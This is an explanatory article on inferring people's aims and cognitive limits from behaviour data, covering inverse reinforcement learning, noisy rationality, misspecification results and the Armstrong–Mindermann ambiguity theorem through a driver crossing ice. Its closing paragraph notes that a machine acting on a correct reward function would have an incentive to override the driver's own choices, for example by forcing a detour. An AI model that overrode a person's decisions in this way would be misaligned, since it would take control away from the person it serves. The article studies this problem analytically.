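# Learning Human Limitations and Bounded Rationality from Behaviour Data Alone

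## What does it mean to learn a person's limits from behaviour alone?

Learning a person's limits from behaviour alone means using records of what they did to infer both what they were trying to achieve and which limits on their perception, memory, knowledge or planning made them fall short. These are hard to separate, because a person who fails at one aim can look just like a person who succeeds at another. Researchers in artificial intelligence, economics and cognitive science all study this problem. It matters in practice for software that assists people or acts for them, which should serve their aims without copying their errors.

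Suppose a driver goes straight over a patch of ice on most winter mornings, where a careful driver would steer round it. The car's log records the position, speed, steering and braking for every trip. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) uses a small simulated road of this kind, with ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars. At least five explanations fit such a log, and what a helpful system should do next depends on which is correct.

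| Why the driver crossed the ice | What lies behind it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Did not see it | A limit on perception | A warning |
| Saw it but misjudged the grip | A limit on knowledge | A recommended speed, or automatic slowing |
| Could not plan a way round in time | A limit on planning | An earlier warning, or another route |
| Was in a hurry and accepted the risk | An aim | Leaving the driver alone, or a faster route |
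| Enjoys sliding | An aim | Leaving the driver alone, if nobody else is at risk |

Simulator studies give some support to the explanations that involve seeing and judging. In *Effects of road surface appearance and low friction warning systems* (2009), 75 people drove a simulator on roads with both visible and invisible ice. Without a warning, they drove more slowly where a slippery stretch looked icy than where the road looked dry. With a warning, they also slowed down on the stretch that looked like ordinary asphalt. The drivers had lacked information, and they used it once the warning supplied it. Ice can be hard to see on real roads too. Winter driving advice from the State of Michigan describes black ice as a very thin, nearly invisible layer that makes the road look wet.

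A warning is not always enough, though. University of Leeds' *Weather related intelligent speed adaptation* (1998) found that British and Finnish drivers had difficulty judging how slippery the road was, and that neither roadside signs nor in-car warnings changed their driving enough. A device that automatically slowed the car on slippery stretches did improve safety there, and overall travel speeds went up. The two studies are compatible, since drivers can slow down when warned and still not slow down enough, because they do not know how much grip they have.

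In both cases the experimenters controlled what information each driver received, so they could connect the driving to its cause. An ordinary car's driving log is recorded without this control.

### States, actions, rewards and planners

The formal work uses a few basic terms, which Steinhardt and Evans illustrate with a car in an essay on the pitfalls of inferring values from behaviour. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the car's location and orientation. An *action* is something the driver can do in that state, such as turning the wheel or braking. A *transition function* gives the probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The *policy*, written π, is the rule for what the person does in each state. The *reward function*, R, scores each combination of state and action and represents the person's aim.

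In Banerjee and colleagues' simulated road, a driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which ends the trip. The driver also loses 1 point for each move straight ahead and 2 for each diagonal move. Ice has no penalty of its own, but the car slips left or right on it with probability 0.4. Suppose a parked car stands on each side of an ice patch, so that any slip ends in a crash. Driving straight ahead then earns an expected 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 points, minus a few for the moves. A detour around the parked cars takes two diagonal moves out and two back, so it earns 100 − 8 = 92 points. A driver who sees everything and calculates without error takes the detour.

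Something has to turn the scores into conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call it the *planner*: a function p that takes a reward function and yields a policy, so that

p(R) = π.

A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is one way to split a person's policy into a planner p and an aim R that together produce it. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blind spots.

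Two such pairs fit the ice driver's behaviour. In one, R is the scoring above and p leaves the ice out of the driver's beliefs about the road, so going straight seems to give the highest score. In the other, p is flawless and R includes a bonus for driving on ice. The bonus has to reach about 75 points, three-quarters of the value of arriving, before a flawless planner gives up the detour. Most people would find that absurd for a commuter, but they would be relying on what they already know about commuters, since both pairs produce the same crossing. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of a policy does not single out the right pair.

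### Inferring the aim or copying the action

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the usual name for inferring R from observed actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for a policy that scores well. The inverse problem starts from samples of the policy and searches for the reward. In the Bayesian version that Steinhardt and Evans set out, the system gives each candidate reward function a prior probability P(R) and updates it on each recorded action a in its state s:

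P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

Each factor after the prior is the probability that a person with reward function R would take that action in that state. Computing this probability requires assuming a planner. Most methods assume one that is optimal apart from random noise, so a long run of crossings shifts their estimate towards the person liking ice.

*Imitation learning* leaves out the reward and fits a policy directly to the data, so that the machine does in each state what the person would have done. Banerjee and colleagues consider it effective when data are abundant and new situations resemble the recorded ones, and researchers have used it successfully to model highway driving. Its weakness here is that a faithful copy of the ice driver crosses the ice whichever of the five explanations is true.

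Armstrong and Mindermann say that learning the reward is more attractive when a machine must outperform the person, transfer to new environments or be interpretable. Steinhardt and Evans compare people driving in the 1930s with a self-driving car in 2016. The drivers' wish to arrive safely carries over to the car much better than their hand and foot movements do.

### Bounded rationality

The idea that a theory of choice should include the chooser's limits goes back to Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he criticised "economic man", an idealised figure with ample knowledge of the options, stable preferences and the skill to compute which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people carry out such computations in choices of any complexity. He wrote that some of the constraints on a choice lie "within the skin of the biological organism", including limits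 on how fast an animal can move and how much it can compute.

Simon's model distinguishes all the alternatives open to a person from the smaller set that the person considers. The person may not consider the detour round the ice, even though it is open to them. Simon also allowed for people to score outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, with the *aspiration level* as the boundary. For example, someone selling a house who has decided that $15,000 is acceptable can take the first offer that reaches it, without working out the highest price any buyer might pay.

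The phrase "bounded rationality" came slightly later, in Simon's 1957 book *Models of Man*, according to McSweeney's *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* now applies it to a range of descriptive, normative and prescriptive accounts that depart from perfect rationality. The narrower sense that matters for inference is choosing as well as one's limited time, information and computing power allow.

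*Resource-rational analysis*, a research programme that cognitive scientists developed in the 2010s, makes that sense precise by defining the best way of deciding as the one that gives the best results once the time, memory and attention it uses are counted against it. In Edge's *Humans*, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths relates the approach to *bounded optimality*, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in artificial intelligence.

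A person's errors stop looking arbitrary when they can be traced to the environment where the person learned, which helps anyone trying to infer that person's limits. Banerjee and colleagues compare a driver with long experience in North Dakota, who has learned to look out for ice, with one from southern California, who may have learned to ignore it. Ignoring ice saves attention in Los Angeles and has almost no downside there. The same habit becomes a limit when the driver moves north, and a system with data on where the driver learned to drive would have some basis for predicting it.

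Armstrong and Mindermann accept that one could in theory redefine many biases as optimal in some ancestral environment, but they consider this extremely difficult in practice. It would also require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. The objection seems strongest for biases that people share as a species. A habit of ignoring ice has a shorter history that somebody could check, although the driving log from the new town would not contain that history.

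### Slips and systematic errors

A person's limits can cause random slips or systematic errors, and systematic errors are easy to mistake for preferences because both produce regular behaviour. Suppose a driver crosses the same patch of ice on ten mornings out of ten. If the driver had a one in ten chance each morning of drifting onto it by accident, such as through a jerk of the hand on the wheel, and each morning were independent of the others, the chance of ten crossings would be one in ten billion. The repetition is therefore good evidence against a slip. It is much weaker evidence that the driver likes ice, because a driver who never notices the ice would also cross it every time.

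*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) divides errors more finely, by the stage at which they arise. People may confuse the goal with a similar one. They may plan only a few steps ahead and lock themselves out of the house because they didn't bring the keys. Or they may occasionally take an action that wasn't in the plan. Planning only a few steps ahead is often a sensible use of limited effort, so a boundedly rational person can still get locked out.

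Ordinary observers seem to reason similarly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, found that people give several rival explanations for the same actions, citing false beliefs and temptation rather than random error.

### What "alone" leaves out

*Bottom-up inference* uses recorded actions to work out a person's limits and aims. *Top-down inference* explains the actions using stated aims or a theory of how people think. For example, if we know that the ice driver wants above all to get to work unhurt, we can infer that the crossing is probably an error, which leaves the easier question of which error it is.

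de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes a case for not relying on behaviour by itself. People care about much more than their actions can demonstrate, so a machine has to predict the rest of their values from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx proposes to infer values from other values as well as from behaviour, with a statistical model of how beliefs and desires produce action.

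Learning from behaviour "alone" means here that the system has records of what people did in each situation but no statements of what they wanted. This excludes interviews, surveys, instructions and ratings. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts commands, requests and guidance as behaviour "broadly construed". That broader definition would include the driver's remark "I hate this road when it's icy", which the one used here excludes.

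The restriction to behaviour limits only the information the system has about the person. It may still have a map, a weather report, a good simulator of the car and the exact location of the ice. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume perfect knowledge of both the environment and the person's policy.

Raw recordings are not already divided into states and actions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Before the inference begins, somebody has to decide whether the blow is an action that reveals the pilot's values or an involuntary movement, more like a sneeze. This problem arises less often with steering and braking signals from a car, which is one reason driving is a convenient test case.

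### Predicting, explaining and helping

Predicting an action, explaining it, and deciding which part of the explanation to help with are separate tasks that are easy to confuse. For the ice driver, prediction is the least demanding. A program can forecast tomorrow's crossings by counting past ones, without any assumptions about the driver's mind, and all five explanations lead to the same forecast on the usual road in the usual weather.

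Two explanations that fit the same behaviour can make different predictions when the situation changes. If a warning light comes on, a driver who slid because he had not seen the ice will probably slow down, and one who enjoys sliding will not. An explanation therefore supports predictions about situations that are missing from the log, and a wrong explanation can make those predictions badly wrong. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that the player preferred to lose.

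Accurate predictions in new situations still do not establish what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or expects to relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans nevertheless think an AI assistant should avoid offering him cigarettes at random times, and they attribute this judgement to human experience with addiction.

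Sometimes it is easy to decide how to help. MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* describes an experiment by the psychologists Warneken and Tomasello in which a man carrying a stack of books bangs them against the doors of a closed cabinet. An 18-month-old child walks over and opens the doors. The child acted on what the man was trying to do rather than on a prediction of his next move, which would have been another bang. The man also made a puzzled noise, a kind of clue that most behaviour logs lack.

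The driver in a hurry is harder to help. Russell points out that people organise their behaviour in layers, from higher-level goals down to small actions. The driver may cross the ice to arrive on time, but may have left late because they underestimate the journey every morning. A system could help by finding a quicker road or suggesting an earlier alarm, and the driver's preference between these can't be determined from the log. Whoever builds the system has to add a *normative assumption* about what counts as a mistake or an aim, because this can't be learned from behaviour alone.

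## What goes wrong if every action is read as roughly what the person wanted?

*Noisy rationality* is the usual assumption that people choose optimally apart from random noise. A noisily rational person makes expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. The standard formula, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality, is

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value).

The value of an action is the total reward a person can expect after taking it, and β measures how reliably the person picks the action with the highest value. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the choices approach perfect rationality.

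With only two routes, dividing one probability by the other gives the difference in value directly:

V(ice) − V(clear) = ln(P(ice) / P(clear)) / β

Suppose the driver crosses the ice in 70 of 100 runs and takes the clear road in the other 30. The formula then values the icy route above the clear one by ln(0.7/0.3)/β, or about 0.85/β, which is 8.5 points if β is assumed to be 0.1. But on the simulated road described earlier, the detour was worth about 75 points more than the ice to anyone who saw everything. A system given the rest of the scoring would have to account for both amounts by crediting the driver with a bonus of about 84 points for driving on ice, compared with 100 points for arriving at all.

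We cannot infer β from the 100 runs, because the choices depend only on the product of β and the difference in value. But getting β wrong is fairly harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward function, which does not change how it ranks policies. They also proved that, if we assume noisy rationality, any other mistake about the person can change the ranking.

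### Random slips and repeated mistakes

If a driver wants the clear road but drifts onto the ice by accident on 10 mornings in 100, the estimate is ln(0.1/0.9)/β, or about −2.2/β, which has the right sign. Accidents of this kind favour no particular action in the long run, so the intended action remains the most frequent, and a longer log makes the estimate more reliable.

Now suppose a driver takes the icy road on 70 of 100 mornings because it is too dark to see the ice, and takes the clear road on the other 30, when the ice is visible. The formula still gives +0.85/β, a liking for ice, even though the driver avoided the ice every time they knew about it. More data makes matters worse by narrowing the margin of error around the wrong answer. After 100 mornings, the 95% confidence interval for the estimate is about 0.42/β to 1.28/β. After 10,000 mornings with the same proportions, it is 0.80/β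 to 0.89/β.

A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, distinguishes this from the familiar problem of having too little data. In his example of a straight line fitted to a curve, the slope depends on which stretch of the curve the points came from, even if there are plenty of them. Likewise, a model would infer opposite tastes for the same driver from a log of light mornings and a log of dark mornings.

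Steinhardt also considers a shop whose customers prefer cold drinks on warm days but whose purchase records leave out the weather. A model fitted to these records may attribute the preference to something else that varies with temperature, or it may estimate that customers value the drinks more equally than they do and treat the remaining variation as noise. The ice driver's log has the same problem if it omits how dark it was.

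Skalse and Abate show that assuming noisy rationality recovers the policy that would be best for the person exactly when, in every state, the person takes the truly best action more often than any other. With two options, this means the person must be wrong less than half the time. A driver who misses the ice on 30 mornings in 100 meets this condition, but one who misses it on 70 does not. Assuming noisy rationality is still better than assuming perfect optimality, which tolerates no error.

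### Missing information and missed deadlines

Steinhardt and Evans give several cases in which a model infers the wrong preference because it is wrong about what the person knew. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the model assumes they knew it was closed, it will rule out that they wanted a drink and infer some other aim, such as going for a walk. Someone else takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

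In another case, the system observes only the keys a person presses on a laptop. The person keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them, so the system might infer that they intend to reset passwords repeatedly. A standard model of limited information does not easily fix this, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

In their most detailed example, Alice has nine days to finish a somewhat tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or wait, which leaves it unchanged. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The system is given the utility lost by working and has to infer R, which represents how much she cares about finishing.

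A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting gains nothing. But people who care about a task often leave it to the last minute. One explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a one-day delay matters much more when it starts now than when it starts later. Suppose Alice values the work at −1 and the reward, which arrives the day after she works, at 2.5, and she divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25. Working tomorrow looks better, at −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33, so she waits. She makes the same comparison every morning until day nine, when she can no longer put the task off and does it because 0.25 is better than nothing.

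Steinhardt and Evans ran two models on Alice's behaviour. The "Optimal" model treats her as rational apart from an unknown amount of random noise. The "Possibly Discounting" model allows that she may instead be a hyperbolic discounter, and estimates the degree of discounting together with R.

She waits on day one, and under the Optimal model this is already evidence that R is small compared with the effort of the work. Each further day of waiting adds to that evidence. By the end of day six, this model assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort it takes. Under the Possibly Discounting model, that probability never gets as high, because discounting could also explain the waiting.

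When Alice does the task on day nine, the Optimal model's estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it started. No nearly rational person behaves as she did, so the model fits the whole sequence with a high level of noise. After nine days of data, it has learned almost nothing about how much she cares about the task. A system that acted on the model's day-six estimate would have done worse still, perhaps by removing the task from her calendar.

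### Accurate predictions with the wrong aim

A model with such a mistaken view of Alice will often still predict her behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly on 99% of the days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would bring it below 99%. Designers who select models by predictive accuracy may therefore choose the one that is wrong about the person's purpose.

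If a driving log contains 1,000 steering decisions and only ten involve ice, a model that is wrong about the driver's attitude to ice can mispredict all ten and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own example. Real behaviour has more detail than "worked" or "did not work". A student preparing for an exam studies differently from one reading for pleasure, and a model that captured the student's goal should predict those details better. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable, but point to a case where similar hopes failed. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet language models built on trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated a sentence as a plain sequence. One possible remedy they suggest is to identify the predictions most closely tied to the person's aims and concentrate on getting those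 right.

The available records make this harder. Companies mostly hold short records of many people, in which a difference between two people may reflect different plans or different stages of the same plan. Long records of one person exist, but they tend to cover only what the person did online. For example, they may show a student reading course notes for months but leave out the exam.

### Biases as changes to one equation

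These examples do not show how much harm the noisy-rationality assumption does in general. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this by simulating people with known biases. The same test would not work with volunteers, because an experimenter cannot choose their biases and has no independent record of what they really want.

They started from the Bellman equation, the standard description of optimal planning:

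V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value V of a state s is the immediate reward r from the best action a plus the discounted value of the next state s′, averaged over possible next states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces a range of biased planners.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
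|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Worse actions also get some weight | Noisy rationality |
| The probabilities P | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are | Illusion of control |
| The probabilities P | Good or bad outcomes seem more likely than they are | Optimism or pessimism |
| The reward r | Large amounts are compressed and losses weigh differently from gains | Loss aversion |
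| The sum of present and future reward | A maximum over time replaces the sum | Caring only about the most intense moment |
| The discount factor γ | It is lower, or planning stops after a few steps | Short-sightedness |
| The discount factor γ | The near future is discounted steeply and the far future gently | Hyperbolic discounting |

A driver who overestimates the tyres' grip has the wrong transition model P, and a driver who cannot plan a way round in time stops planning too soon.

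In the main experiment, Chan and colleagues generated 20 small random environments with 64 candidate reward functions each. They simulated a biased person, ran the inference on up to 30 of the person's steps, and recorded the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the final probability assigned to the true reward function. Lower scores are better. If all 64 candidates start equally likely, a system that ignores the behaviour scores ln 64, or about 4.2.

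When the inference assumed noisy rationality but the person had a systematic bias, the log loss could be higher than with no inference at all, because the evidence had lowered the probability assigned to the truth. One example uses a small icy grid with holes to avoid and two rewards to collect. A person who plans at most four steps ahead does not consider the further reward and walks to the nearer one. A noisily rational person would take that path only if the nearer reward were not much smaller than the other. The inference therefore assigns the two rewards about the same value, when the person may value the distant one far more.

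### Why a known bias can be informative

More surprisingly, when the inference was given the correct model of the bias, it sometimes did better with a biased person than with a perfectly rational one. This was true for at least one setting of every type of bias except the one based on loss aversion.

Rational people with different aims often behave identically. Chan and colleagues prove this with a choice between two actions, one worth nothing and the other worth θ points, where θ is an unknown positive whole number. A rational person always takes the second action, so their choices don't reveal θ. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it about 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. With enough observations, the error rate reveals θ exactly. This works only if β is known, because 88% could equally mean that θ is 1 and β is 2.

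The same effect appeared in a driving simulation, in which a car has to merge into a right-hand lane containing two slower cars. The simulated drivers put one of four weights on keeping their speed, and they differed in how many steps ahead they planned. When they planned seven steps ahead, all four kinds of driver merged between the two cars. When they planned three or five steps ahead, the drivers with the highest weight on speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, and the others merged.

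| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained about the driver's aim |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 |

Guessing among four equally likely weights gives a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The drivers who planned furthest ahead therefore revealed almost nothing about how much they cared about speed. A second inference method, which looks for the single best-fitting reward function, also came closer to the true function when the driver was short-sighted.

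These results are an upper limit on what a real system could achieve, because the inference was given each driver's exact planning horizon and the second method started its search from the true reward function. The results with a partly correct bias model seem more useful in practice. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength still gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

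### How accurate does the model of the person have to be?

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct inference about what the person wanted. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives two answers.

The discouraging result applies to any problem with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel by any angle. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but whose true reward function is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half the largest possible value. Hong and colleagues construct such a person by changing the probabilities of the actions in the data and almost nothing else. They consider this unlikely in practice, since real biases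 do not depend on which actions happened to be recorded.

Their encouraging answer requires a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as one component of the reward increases, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. If the condition holds with some constant c > 0 for both the real person and the model, then

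expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person.

The bound is proportional to the error in the model, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the situations the person encounters. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

The condition is more demanding than the ice-cream example suggests, because it has to hold in every situation. Once a driver has passed the last patch of ice, a liking for ice no longer affects their behaviour, so the condition seems to fail there. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it. The bound on the model's error can also be very loose. If the person has mistaken beliefs about how their actions affect the world, the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a discount factor γ of 0.99.

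Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring than the theorem. In grid navigation and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the assumed model. They also collected games from ten people, who tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the inferred reward became more accurate. In all these tests the unknown aim was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which leaves few ways to be badly wrong. A driver's aims can vary in many more ways, since the driver may like ice, be in a hurry or want to spare the tyres.

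Skalse and Abate studied that larger space, in which any reward function is possible. In 2022 they assumed that a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong model of how the world responds to actions, would still lead to a reward function with similar implications to the true one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. For the standard models, however small the mistake in either quantity, it is impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one.

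A commute illustrates their argument about discounting. Suppose a driver can go to work directly or through a village, and we add 900 points to the reward for entering the village and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it on the next step. If the driver's discount factor is 0.9, the two changes cancel exactly, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. The driver behaves as before, so nobody can tell from a log of the driver's behaviour whether the changes are there. For a system that uses 0.91, they make the village route 10 points worse. Multiplying both changes by a thousand makes it 10,000 points worse, which outweighs everything else in the reward function.

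Misjudging how slippery the ground is has a similar effect. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. A reward of −1 for the straight move and +2 for each diagonal one averages +1, so a person who expects to slip goes right. A system that assumes the ground is firm cannot tell from the person's behaviour whether the reward is this one or +1 for every move to the right, although on firm ground the two would lead the person in opposite directions.

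Small errors in the recorded policy can also matter. A driver who crosses the ice 51 times in 100 and one who crosses 49 times have almost the same policy, but noisy rationality assigns them opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate show that excluding people who barely care either way, by requiring a minimum size for the reward function, does not restore the guarantee.

They also criticise the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Two reward functions can be numerically close yet rank every policy in opposite order, as the two drivers show. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

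The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the negative theorems concern the worst case. They allow for aims that no one would seriously attribute to a person, such as a commuter gaining 900,000 points on entering a village and losing a million on leaving it. Excluding such aims can restore some guarantees. For instance, if the reward function is known to reward only a single step, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policy is best. But the exclusion must not rule out the person's true aim, and the judgement that some aims are too strange to consider must be based on something other than the behaviour log.

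Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect new models of behaviour to share these weaknesses, because the proofs assume very little about how people choose. They leave open whether the results extend to loss aversion or to hyperbolic discounting, which Alice appears to do. They advise checking inferred reward functions carefully and combining behaviour with other data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) likewise concludes that methods using behaviour alone inevitably depend on strong assumptions about how aims produce actions. It describes earlier work that estimated either β or a person's mistaken beliefs from tasks in which the aim was already known. In one driving task, researchers estimated drivers' skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit an obstacle.

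## Can complete knowledge of behaviour separate aims from limits?

The mistakes described so far came from assuming the wrong planner. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a system cannot instead learn both the planner and the person's aim from the data, however much it has, without some further assumption. They also argued that a general preference for simple explanations, which settles many similar problems, does not settle this one. They proved only part of that second claim, and critics have focused on the unproved part.

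### Any aim fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observing system has complete knowledge of the environment and the person's policy π, including what the person would do in states that never occur. The system can already predict the person perfectly, so further observation would add no information. It still has to *decompose* the policy into a planner p and a reward R. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π.

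Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This holds because one possible planner returns π for every reward function, including R. The ice driver may want to get to work unhurt, to slide as often as possible or to wear out the tyres, and for each of these aims some planner produces exactly the recorded driving. Complete knowledge of the policy therefore rules out no aims, only planners that could not produce the policy from any aim.

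Most people would want to exclude a planner that ignores its input, because it hardly looks like a way of pursuing an aim. But excluding it requires a claim about how people work, which is not in the driving log. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that what ought to be never follows from what is without extra assumptions.

The Bayesian inference described earlier has the same gap, because the probability of a policy under each reward function depends on the planner:

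P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

The probability of each aim given the behaviour is undefined until somebody supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Suppose a driver is equally likely to enjoy ice or to want to avoid it, and the driver's planner is flawless with probability q and otherwise never notices ice and takes the straight road across it. A driver who enjoys ice crosses it with either planner, while one who wants to avoid it crosses only with the unobservant planner. After seeing a crossing, the system should therefore assign probability 1/(2 − q) to the driver enjoying ice, which is 91% if q is 0.9 and 53% if q is 0.1. A thousand more crossings on the same road would not change either figure, because a driver who enjoys ice and an unobservant driver who wants to avoid it would both cross every time.

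The possible cost of choosing the wrong aim is large. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the best expected total reward anyone could have earned and what the policy earns:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Whatever policy a machine follows on the person's behalf, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. An example with two actions shows where the half comes from. Suppose scores range from −1 to 1, and a machine driving for the person always goes round the ice. If the true aim scores crossing at 1 and going round at −1, the regret is 2, the largest possible. A machine that always crosses also has a regret of 2 if the aim is the opposite. Choosing by coin toss scores 0 on average under either aim, so its regret is 1, and no other policy can guarantee less.

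This is a worst-case result, and it does not establish how probable the bad aims are. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved it in 2017 for a machine that sees a corrupted version of its reward. NeurIPS accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018. In the published reviews, one reviewer thought that extending the theorem to human preferences had not taken much work, and regarded the result about simplicity as the paper's main contribution.

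### Three explanations that always fit

Some compatible pairs exist whatever the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three that they call *degenerate*. The first combines an *indifferent* planner, p_π, which follows the person's policy whatever the reward function, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The second combines a *greedy* planner, p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function, R_π, that gives one point for doing what the policy prescribes and nothing for anything else. The third reverses the signs of both parts of the greedy pair, so the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward and the reward function penalises what the person does.

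In the table below, the icy stretch is a single choice between two actions. The last two rows use the simulated road from earlier, with its points divided by 100. The *intended pair* is the one people would accept as a sensible account of the driver, which here is that the driver wants to arrive safely and overlooks the ice.

| Pair | Score for crossing | Score for going round | How the planner chooses |
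|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, no aim: (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | Crosses, whatever the scores are |
| Greedy planner, rewarded for following the policy: (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score |
| Double negative of the greedy pair: (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score |
| Intended pair: (p, R) | About 0.2 | 0.92 | Takes the road that looks better, without noticing the ice |
| Double negative of the intended pair: (−p, −R) | About −0.2 | −0.92 | Takes the road that looks worse, without noticing the ice |

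The driver crosses the ice in every row, but a machine that adopted a row's scores as its goal would behave very differently depending on the row. With the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to do anything. With the greedy pair, it would keep the driver on the ice for ever, since that pair implies the driver has never made a mistake. With the double negative of the greedy pair, it would steer round the ice, but it would also prevent the driver from stopping at red lights. The bottom row counts arriving at work as a loss and hitting a parked car as a gain.

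Researchers in the field accept that the reversed pairs fit the behaviour. On the podcast AXRP (2020), host Daniel Filan asked AI safety researcher Rohin Shah whether someone who acts perfectly on one set of preferences is indistinguishable from someone who does the worst possible thing by the opposite set. Shah agreed that this is a problem without additional assumptions.

### Why watching more situations does not help

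Ambiguity is an old problem in inverse reinforcement learning, and more data resolves some of it. Armstrong and Mindermann start from a classification by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. Some ambiguity is harmless, because doubling all the driver's scores or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which route is best. Experiments can reduce other ambiguity. If a flawless driver crosses the ice to avoid a long detour, we don't know how much they dislike ice, but we can shorten the detour until they switch. Each new road narrows the range of possible scores for ice, because we know that this driver always takes the best route.

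If we don't know how the driver plans, observing the driver on a new road may not rule out any explanation of the behaviour. Suppose the driver crosses unmarked ice but goes round it whenever a warning light comes on. The natural explanation is that the driver wants to avoid ice and had not seen it, but the behaviour also fits a driver who loves sliding but gets flustered by warning lights and turns away. Testing a spoken warning, or a passenger who points at the ice, would add no information, because the complete policy already includes the driver's reaction to both. Whatever the reaction is, we can make either explanation fit by adding another assumption about how the driver plans.

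The complete policy also covers situations in which somebody manipulates the driver, such as an advertising campaign that gets the driver to slide at every opportunity. In one compatible pair, the planner is flawless and the aim includes a clause about sliding after the campaign, while in another the aim never changes and the campaign has taken over the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann define *overriding* a person's reward function as putting the person in a situation where their own policy has high regret by that function. This definition helps distinguish an informative advertisement from a manipulative one, but applying it requires choosing a pair first.

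Under this definition, even a machine with the right pair has an incentive to override the driver if the reward function doesn't include respect for the driver's own decisions. On the simulated road, forcing the driver to take the detour raises the expected score from about 20 points to 92.

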